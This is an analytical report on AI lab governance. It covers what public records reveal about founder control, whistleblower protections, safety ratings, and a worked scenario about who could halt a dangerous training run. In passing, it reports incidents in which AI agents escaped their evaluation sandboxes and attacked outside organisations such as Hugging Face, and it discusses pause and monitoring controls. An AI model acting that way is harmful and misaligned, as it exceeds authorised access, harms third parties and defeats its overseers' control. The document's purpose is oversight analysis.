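A private American lab doesn't have to publish its accounts, its list of shareholders or the minutes of its board meetings. Outsiders have to work out whether anyone can overrule the founder from documents that mostly serve other purposes. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is very hard to know how well a company is governed when it has to disclose so little.

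| Source | What an outsider can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| State charter | Classes of shares, their votes and the investors' vetoes | Who owns the shares, and private agreements on how to vote them |
| Form D, the US notice of a private share sale | Directors, senior officers and the sum raised | Voting rights and most investors' names |
| British company register | Directors, shareholders, voting rights and main owners | Private agreements among shareholders |
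| Safety framework | What the lab promises to do about dangerous models | Whether it keeps the promises |
| Model report | The tests and safeguards the lab describes | Other tests, and often who approved the release |
| Competition decision | How much influence an investor has | Confidential figures, and anything unrelated to competition |
| Court exhibits | Contracts, emails and sworn testimony | Anything the parties aren't fighting over |
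| Leaks | Whatever the source had | Whether the terms changed later |
| Whistleblowers | What happened inside the lab | Often, the documents that would prove it |

Outsiders can easily find a lab's directors on Form D, which a company should file within 15 days of first selling shares in an offering. But startups sometimes file late or not at all, because failing to file does not by itself make the sale unlawful.

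Lawsuits and government investigations can reveal much more. Uber's private terms on board seats became public when Benchmark attached the contracts to its complaint, and outsiders learned from Zico Kolter's sworn testimony that OpenAI's safety committee had delayed two releases. California's investigation uncovered dozens of losses of control that OpenAI had not made public. All of this came out after a serious dispute or accident, so lawsuits and investigations are a poor source of early warning.

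### Charters and the agreements behind them

Anyone can order a Delaware company's charter from the state for a fee. Zach Stein-Perlman did so for Anthropic in 2024 and shared the versions online, where Willison (2026) later found them. The earliest, from 2021, gives the company's purpose as developing AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit.

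The charter answered one important question about Anthropic's trust. The company had said only that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the website AI Lab Watch, gives the actual thresholds. From November 2025, such a change needed the support of either 85% of all voting shares, or all three of these groups:

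- 75% of the founders' voting common shares
- half of the preferred shares from the first funding round
- 75% of the other voting preferred shares

Three quarters of the board also had to agree. These were the rules in the 2024 charter, before Anthropic redesigned its shares for the 2026 listing.

The post concluded that public information was not enough to work out who held those votes. Some shares from one funding round carried votes and others did not, and nothing showed which investors had which. The charter also defines "Founders" by reference to a separate voting agreement, which was not public.

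Companies have to file their charters, but they usually keep shareholder and voting agreements private. Suppose a charter gives every share one vote and the founder owns 20% of the shares. If the owners of another 35% have signed an agreement to vote as the founder directs, the founder controls 55% of the votes. Someone who read only the charter would think the investors were in charge.

A charter also can't show whether anyone uses the rights it grants. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that the trust would eventually elect three of Anthropic's five directors. The trust gained that right in November 2024, but its appointees did not become a majority until April 2026, so for about 17 months a reader of the charter would have misjudged the balance of power.

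Willison notes that public benefit corporations don't have to file the yearly public tax documents that nonprofits do. Delaware requires them to report to their shareholders on their public benefit at least every two years, but they don't have to show that report to anyone else.

### Ineffable Intelligence on the British register

Britain's company register is free to search and more revealing. CorpSignals' *Ineffable Intelligence Ltd*, a summary of the register from about June 2026, lists one owner in the "75%+" band, an unnamed British resident. Kahn found that the investor who set up the company had left the register's list of main owners by then. The owner is therefore almost certainly David Silver.

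If Silver has 75% of the votes, he can win any shareholder vote, including one to rewrite the company's articles (the British equivalent of a charter). This would make Ineffable one of the clearest cases of founder control.

But CorpSignals, which sells business leads, warns that its figures may be inaccurate. The 75% figure may also predate the $1.1 billion funding round in April, which valued the company at $5 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, the new investors own about 22%, leaving 78% for Silver, the staff and all earlier investors. Silver could still hold 75% only if the staff and earlier investors had very little or his shares carried extra votes.

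An outsider could settle this from the register. Ineffable filed statements of new shares in March, April and May 2026, which must describe the voting rights of each share class. Its first yearly confirmation statement, which normally lists the shareholders, was due in early December.

None of this would reveal a private agreement that gave the investors a veto. The British government might know of one, because its fund Sovereign AI (2026) announced an investment in Ineffable in April. Members of Parliament can question ministers about the terms. Anyone can request the documents under freedom of information law, but the government can often withhold them to protect commercial interests.

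### What four labs have made public

The next table compares Ineffable with three other labs, using the latest evidence for each. "None" means the lab had not published such a document by the date given. "Not found" means outside reviewers looked for one and reported finding nothing. "Unknown" means the evidence is inconclusive, so the lab may well have the policy or may even have published it.

| | Safe Superintelligence (August 2026) | Thinking Machines (November 2026) | xAI (July 2026) | Ineffable Intelligence (September 2026) |
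|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board members | Unknown | Mira Murati, others unknown | Published, as SpaceX's board | Published on the register |
| Voting control | Unknown | Leaked in 2025, never confirmed | Published in SpaceX's prospectus | One owner with 75% or more in about June |
| Safety framework | None by December 2025, unknown since | None by December 2025, unknown since | Published | Unknown |
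| Who decides on releases | Unknown | Unknown | Not found | Unknown |
| Whistleblowing policy | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, but California law requires an internal channel | Unknown |

xAI discloses the most about its votes, mainly because its owner had to publish a prospectus. Its "not found" comes from Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking a dangerous test result to a decision about release.

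Safe Superintelligence is the most secretive of the four. According to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), it has raised $7 billion and has just over 50 employees. So little was known about its operations in August that the newspaper had to rely on an investor's remark for the date of its first model. Some investors were reportedly pressing Ilya Sutskever for a product, but it is unknown whether they have any voting rights.

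A lab could disclose most of this missing information in an afternoon. Naming the directors, or the person who approves releases, would not reveal research to competitors.

### What a prospectus adds

Even professional analysts couldn't tell who controlled Anthropic before it filed to go public. PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, listed founder control and the trust's future as open questions that only the prospectus would resolve. Anthropic (2026) sent a confidential draft of the prospectus to the US securities regulator on June 1, and the public version appeared 147 days later, on October 26. Outsiders then had 24 days to study the structure before the shares began trading on November 19.

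The prospectus shows that the co-founders hold a majority of general votes, because their single share always carries 50.1%, however many other voting shares there are. Anthropic also disclosed that its strategic business partners mostly hold shares without votes. Those shares generally gain a vote if a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer, but this would not reduce the founders' percentage of the vote.

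Anthropic was due to issue that share just before the offering, so the listing created this form of founder control as well as revealing it. The listing also made Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which let such companies opt out of the requirement that most directors be independent. Investors may therefore be wrong to expect a stock market listing to weaken a founder's control.

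SpaceX's prospectus did the same for xAI. But a list of directors and share classes doesn't show who would decide whether to release a dangerous model, and Anthropic's prospectus doesn't make that clear either.

Another weakness of a prospectus as evidence about safety is that companies write it to sell shares and protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's prospectus mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and plays down how much the company would sacrifice for safety. Still, investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so its factual claims deserve more trust than those in a blog post.

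Listed companies also have to keep disclosing information. For example, they must normally announce a director's departure within four business days. Anthropic was still private when Jay Kreps resigned from its board in May 2026, so it had no such deadline.

### Three ratings of the labs

Researchers have tried to turn this scattered information into scores. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, grades companies twice a year. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores how much companies publish about their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares companies' written safety promises with standard practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

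| | AI Safety Index | Foundation Model Transparency Index | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2026 | December 2025 | December 2025 |
| Companies covered | 9 | 13 | 12 |
| Method | Seven experts grade six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators | Researchers score 100 indicators | Researchers score 65 weighted criteria |
| Results | C+ for Anthropic, down to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral | 95 out of 100 for IBM, down to 14 for xAI and Midjourney, with an average of 40 | 34% for Anthropic, down to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18% |
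| What it measures | Documents and some practice | Disclosure | Written promises |

All three leave out Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Ineffable. This is understandable, since there is little to score, but it means the labs outsiders know least about avoid a low grade.

Musk's xAI scores badly in outside assessments. The Future of Life Institute lowered xAI's overall grade from D to F between the last two editions of its safety index, and also gave it an F for governance. Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls, got a D+ overall. Some of xAI's low marks may reflect secrecy rather than bad practice, because it did not answer the institute's survey, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai did. The institute also has its own agenda, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised.

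The AI Safety Index covers what labs do in practice, including benchmark results and past incidents, but it missed the most important safety failure of the year. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its broad set of evaluations. The reviewers' evidence ran only to June 3, 2026, weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside such evaluations. The reviewers could hardly have predicted the attack, since OpenAI's own engineers had misread the early signs.

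Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess only what companies put in writing, but their results bear most directly on who can stop a founder. They found that most companies say they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero.

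These scores are low even compared with what existing practices would achieve. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance, where the median is 20%. Governance is where labs could most easily borrow from older industries, since appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor requires no new science.

However good a lab's framework is, outsiders still have to rely on the lab's own account of its tests. California's SB 53 requires labs to publish parts of that account, but lets them redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They have to explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The act does not require model reports to include the name of the person who approved the release.

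### Whistleblowers under SB 53

An employee may be the only person who can tell an outsider what a lab has left out. SB 53 bars every frontier developer, large or small, from punishing or silencing certain employees who report dangers. Under the text reproduced by AGORA, the employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The lab then has to prove, to a higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can order a temporary remedy while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order.

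But the act protects only a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's own managers or a colleague with authority to investigate, but not to journalists or outside evaluators.

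Suppose a founder orders a lawful training run that the safety team considers extremely dangerous. The act would protect a member of that team who reported it to the attorney general. It probably would not protect an engineer who keeps the chips running, because managing safety risks is not part of that engineer's job. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations of the law, but this run is lawful.

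SB 53's special protections also depend on who receives the report. They do not cover telling the outside evaluator METR about a danger. Tomek Korbak said OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, though the company disputes this.

Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must give them monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors see these reports at least once a quarter, except for anyone accused in them. A founder on the board would therefore normally see them, and in a lab with a small safety team, might easily guess who had written one.

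The public may learn very little from any of this. Reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law, although the attorney general can pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. From January 2027 he must publish a yearly summary that omits names. A whistleblower's report could stop the training run only if it led him to sue under a more general law.

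British law is broader in one respect, because it can protect workers in any job who disclose a danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. An engineer at Ineffable might therefore have better protection than one doing the same job in San Francisco.

### Evaluators with an employee's access

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. If they keep those promises, evaluators could find dangers without waiting for an employee to risk their career by speaking out.

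Anthropic's experience shows why this level of access matters. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had reached the internet and broken into real organisations' systems. If each incident appeared in only one transcript, an outsider who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had less than a 3% chance of seeing any of them. An evaluator who could search every transcript, as an employee can, would have had a far better chance.

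According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus suggests that the company still intends to keep the promise. The signs at OpenAI are mixed. It fired Korbak, its technical contact for METR, within weeks of Altman's promise, but later agreed that it should keep working with outside evaluators. The evaluators' names, start dates and contract terms would show real progress.

The contracts matter because access alone does not stop a dangerous decision. Amodei compared his plan to bank supervision, where officials work inside the banks they oversee. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that bank supervisors have three things his plan lacks: the bank can't cut off their pay, they can escalate a disagreement through fixed steps, and they can ultimately order the bank to act. An evaluator who depends on the founder for money and access has good reason to avoid a fight.

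### Naming the decision-maker and testing the stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each lab begin by answering a few questions in public, including who inside the company can stop a model and who outside can. A proper answer would contain a named person, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that others can check, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. If nobody has tested it, the lab should admit that. An invented lab might write:

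> Since March 1, our head of safety, Jane Smith, has been able to halt any training run. This year she has challenged 14 decisions, and we changed five of them. She has halted only one run, as a test on June 3 that an outside evaluator watched.

An outsider could check every sentence of this, which isn't true of most safety frameworks. The number of changed decisions may be more informative than the number of stops, because a good challenge can lead a lab to fix a problem before anyone has to halt a run.

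The paper also proposes that labs record each important decision before acting on it. The record would include who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether the lab could still reverse course. The lab would add the outcome later. The public would see a summary with the decision-maker's name, but objectors' names would stay confidential so that junior staff could object safely. Labs would also publish how long each model took to build and how long independent experts took to check it.

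Publication is the first stage. Later, a contract would give an outside supervisor power to block training runs above a certain size, releases of models above a certain level of capability, and the operation of AI agents outside a sandbox. All the participating labs would pay into a common fund for the supervisors, so that no lab paid its own supervisor. Eventually, a law would make the system compulsory.

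Naming the decision-maker would achieve the least at a founder-controlled lab. Everyone already knows that Musk makes the decisions at xAI, and naming him officially would not give anybody the power to overrule or dismiss him. The paper itself accepts that publishing a name is useless if the record can't change anything. An employee named as the decision-maker would also have little secure authority if the founder could fire her, so her lab should also publish who can override or remove her, and the paper does ask for a map of these powers.

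A contract would be more useful, but a founder might refuse to sign it, or sign and later withdraw. The paper acknowledges that a lab facing an expensive stop could restructure or move its work to another country. Under its proposal, the binding stops would take effect only after enough labs had agreed to them, so that the first to sign did not fall behind. A single founder who refused could therefore delay the whole arrangement.

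Personal responsibility could also have bad effects. People who fear blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend, as surgeons do when they refuse very sick patients to keep their death rates low. At an AI lab, this fear might make people more cautious, or it might lead them to collect lots of reassuring test results. The paper proposes judging people by how they decided rather than how things turned out, though that would be hard to do fairly after a disaster.

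The paper also relies mostly on analogy for evidence. It lists fifty older checks, such as juries, quarantine and flight recorders, and acknowledges that these are principles rather than proof. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they could benefit if labs adopted the idea.

None of these objections is a good reason to keep the information secret. Publishing it would cost little, and even a real test of the stop would be cheap by industry standards. Leaving all the computing capacity Anthropic rents from SpaceX idle for an hour would waste about $4 million. The test would show that the off-switch works and somebody knows how to use it. But the founder would have agreed to the test in advance, so it would not show what happens when the founder wants the run to continue.

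## In a worked example, who could act in time?

The AI lab in this example is based in California and incorporated in Delaware, and its founder holds a majority of the board's votes. It had $200 million in revenue last year and has enough cash for two years. It rents 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips from one cloud provider and starts a 100-day training run of slightly more than 10²⁶ operations. On day 40, an internal test shows that the partly trained model can do something that is unacceptable under the lab's safety framework. The founder orders the run to continue and plans to release the model to paying customers on day 110.

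The lab is fictional. The answer to who could stop it also depends on some less visible assumptions:

- The lab has standard contracts with its investors and its cloud provider, and none of them mentions dangerous models.
- No outside evaluator works inside the lab.
- It has no affiliates with revenue and no customers in Europe.
- One employee takes the test result to outsiders on day 45.

### Is the run realistic?

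Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, calculate the cost of a run by dividing its number of operations by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, which gives chip-hours, and multiplying by the hourly rent. An H100 can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and they assume that the main stage of training achieves 15% to 35% of that. A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore take between 80 million and 187 million chip-hours. In 100 days, 50,000 chips provide 120 million chip-hours, which is enough if they reach about 23% of their top speed.

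SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists an H100 rental price of $2.82 an hour. At that price, the cluster costs about $3.4 million a day, or $340 million for the whole run. That total is plausible for a lab of this kind, since the research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost about $490 million.

Such a run would no longer put the lab at the front of the field. xAI's Grok-3 passed 10²⁶ operations in February 2025, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above that threshold by the start of 2027.

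The lab would also need far more money than the run itself costs. At the three companies Denain and Wu studied, final training runs accounted for 10% to 23% of spending on research computing. If the same is true here, the lab spends roughly $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year on research computing, nearly all of it investors' money.

A hundred-day training run may be short. Training times for leading language models have multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020, though Epoch AI expects runs longer than about nine months to be uneconomic. If a nine-month run produced the same bad result on day 40, outsiders would have almost four times as long to act.

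### Who could stop it, and when?

The days in the table come from the fastest relevant precedents and from standard contract terms. Where a precedent took much longer, the table gives that date too.

| Who | Learns of the result | Right or leverage | Earliest stop | Founder's way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists running the training | Day 40 | Refuse to work on it | Day 40, if enough of them refuse | Replace them, or win some of them over |
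| Other directors | Day 40, if somebody tells them | Object or resign | Never | Outvote them |
| Cloud provider | Day 45 | Suspend the account as a security risk, or give 30 days' notice | Day 46 at the speed of the Parler case, day 95 at Microsoft's, day 75 with notice | Resume from a saved copy on another company's chips |
| Investors | Day 45 | Pressure, but no veto over models | Day 86 at the speed of the WeWork revolt | Live off the cash |
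| A shareholder who sues | Day 45 | Derivative suit | Probably never, without a clear breach of the law | Record that the founder weighed the risk |
| Insurers | Day 45, or at renewal | Refuse to renew | Never | Go without insurance |
| California's attorney general | Day 45 | Ask a judge for an injunction | About day 50 with an emergency order, day 142 at the speed of the Uber and Lyft case | Argue that no law forbids the model, and appeal |
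| US Commerce Department | Day 45 | Export-control order | Day 46, but only for foreign staff and users | Continue with American staff and customers |
| European Commission | Day 45 | None, as the lab has no European customers | Never | None needed |

Only the specialists and the cloud provider could plausibly stop the run by themselves before it finished. A judge could also stop it, but only if the attorney general persuaded the judge within days that an unfinished model broke a general law. The date by which investors could act is even more doubtful, because WeWork was running out of money and this lab is not.

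Nearly every date depends on the employee leaking the test result. Without a leak, outsiders might learn nothing until the lab published its release report on day 110. A provider that insisted on 30 days' notice would have to learn of the result by day 70 to stop the run. A court case as slow as the one against Uber and Lyft would have to start by day 13, almost four weeks before the test found anything, to stop the release.

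The lab also has to recognise what it has found. OpenAI's engineers took about two months to understand what their agents' traffic meant, and a similar delay here would last until day 100. But a lab that takes a result seriously can move much faster. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tested its Astra model for a few days, reached a conclusion overnight and made an announcement the next day.

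Stopping the run would not remove the danger, because the model already had the unacceptable capability on day 40. The founder could release a saved copy from that day, or use it inside the lab. Anyone who halted the training would still have to prevent the release.

### What if one fact were different?

**If the lab owned its data centre,** the cloud provider would have no power over the lab, and the chip supplier could not stop the current run. The specialists would then be the only people who could stop it within a day.

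**The lab had more than $500 million in revenue last year.** If its framework promised to halt a run at this point, the founder's order would break California's SB 53. That violation would help both the attorney general and a shareholder who sued. The founder could try to avoid the violation by publishing a weaker framework on day 41.

**If the lab needs new money within a month,** investors gain the most power. Existing investors could block the lab from issuing new shares, and new investors could insist on an independent test before paying. If the money ran out on day 70, the founder could not pay for the last 30 days of computing, which would cost about $100 million. However, a founder short of cash also has more reason to release the model early, and some investors might encourage it.

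**The lab sells in Europe.** The lab should already have notified the European Commission of the training run, but the Commission has no clear power to halt it. If the Commission asked the lab to withdraw the model after release, the lab would usually have ten working days to reply, which would take it to about day 124. The founder could also exclude Europe from the release.

**It keeps the model internal.** The Commission would have nothing to withdraw, and the Commerce Department could restrict only foreign staff. The specialists and the cloud provider would keep their leverage, since the model would still run on rented chips. Internal use can be riskier than it sounds. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say that labs have often not put safeguards on their internal models.

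**If the lab plans an open-weight release,** anyone who can act only after day 110 can no longer help. Investors might gain a little power if their contract requires approval for unusual technology licences. A judge might also see more need for an emergency order, though the lab could argue that publishing the model is protected speech. The founder could respond to any threat by publishing a saved copy at once, so warning the founder first would be unwise.

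### One action can set off another

People who can't stop a model can still alert somebody who can. Amazon, an investor in and supplier to Anthropic, did this just before the US government's June order against Fable. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report that Amazon's researchers were stress-testing the newly released model. The researchers got it to provide restricted information about cyberattacks, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised this with senior officials on a Thursday (Nolan, 2026).

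The government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. the next day and gave it 90 minutes to take its models down, according to an Anthropic source cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The company complied only after the formal order arrived that evening. Amazon had no vote at Anthropic, but its warning helped get a model withdrawn in less than two days.

A fast stop could also give people who need longer to act more time. Suppose the cloud provider suspends the lab on day 46 and the founder needs 30 days to find another cluster. That may be optimistic, since SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting a cluster in 2026 to buying drugs. The run would restart on day 76 and finish on day 130, which would move the release to day 140 and give investors, the attorney general and the remaining staff an extra month. If the specialists also refused to restart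 the run, the founder would have to replace them too.

The leaker should probably tell the provider and the government before telling the investors. An investor who hears first may call the founder, who could then look for the leaker, move copies of the model elsewhere or bring the release forward.

It is also possible that nobody acts. Suppose four people or organisations could each stop the model, and each has a one in four chance of doing so. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. If all four own shares in the lab and decide on the same financial grounds, the chance could be as low as 25%, the same as if only one of them could stop it. Amazon's warning shows that a large shareholder won't always stay silent, but Amazon also had other customers and businesses to protect.

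People may also wait for someone else to go first. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man whose clothing caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. They needed no expertise or permission to press it, while an engineer or cloud provider would have to act against a powerful founder on much less certain evidence.

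Perez also used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of harm from AI, and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible, people sometimes lacked the legal authority and sometimes the technical means, though with AI agents it was mostly the technical means. A veto over the lab in the example would therefore be more useful if somebody had already tested how to shut the model down.

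### What if the test was wrong?

The result on day 40 might be a false alarm. The test might have measured the wrong thing, or the model might have found the answers online. Stopping the run for two weeks to check would leave about $47 million of rented computing idle. It would also delay the release, the lab's income from it, and any good the model would do.

The pause would still be worth its computing cost if it lowered the chance of a $1 billion disaster by about 5 percentage points, or the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.05 percentage points.

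The real cost would probably be below $47 million, because the lab could use the chips for other work. OpenAI continued smaller runs while its largest was on hold in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still describes "great cost and delays", partly because the company had to rebuild its security.

A mistaken government order can hurt many more people. The order against Fable left some customers without the model for 19 days. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Mowshowitz argues that the supposed jailbreak was only a request to "fix this code". He still thinks the government needs the power to take such a model offline if it has a good reason.

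Frequent false alarms could also make a lab less safe. A founder who expects every bad result to end a training run has a reason to order fewer tests, and staff may stop taking alarms seriously.

The best approach is probably to make a short pause easy to start and a longer one harder. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes letting any staff member who fears an imminent, extreme danger trigger an initial pause, with longer pauses needing increasingly senior approval. Staff would have to make a safety case to the board before restarting. The proposal is for a project whose board has legal authority from Congress, so a founder-controlled lab would need someone else to approve the longer pauses.

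OpenAI now has a similar rule for its most serious monitoring alerts. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In the example, such a rule could stop the run on day 40 while the lab repeated the test, but the founder could still order a restart.

Whoever stops a model should also state the conditions for resuming. Of the 40 laws and other governance documents Perez examined, only seven contain binding requirements to stop an AI system. None fully specifies when the system may start again. Anthropic regained permission for Fable in stages, after it trained a filter to block the reported technique. For the lab in the example, a reasonable condition would be that an independent evaluator repeats the test and checks the safeguards.

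### Would a rival simply take the lead?

The founder might accept that the model is dangerous and still argue that stopping would only help a less careful competitor. This is a serious objection to a long pause by one lab. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI itself says that its pause hurt its competitive position and that a lab holding back alone can fall behind.

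But rivals sometimes pause too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that shortly before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had said its own most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. About two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused training. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that on September 12, the heads of both companies called for slower development, and OpenAI delayed its stock market listing.

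This shows that a lab that pauses need not be alone for long. It does not prove that one pause caused the other, since both companies were dealing with incidents in which their models had hacked outsiders. A small private lab would have less influence on its rivals than OpenAI, but also less of a lead to lose. The fictional lab's training run is less than a quarter the size of Grok-3's, which finished almost two years earlier.

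The length of the delay matters too. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight models six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. A two-week pause would use up little of that lead, though a leading lab's lead over its closed rivals may be much smaller. If the dangerous capability was hacking, a longer delay could give defenders time to fix vulnerable systems before anyone could download a similar model.

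The argument is weakest when the founder uses it to justify the release. A lab that fears falling behind could keep training under stronger safeguards and hold the model back until it had fixed the problem. If a rival already had an equally dangerous model, releasing another without adequate safeguards would give more people access to the same capability.
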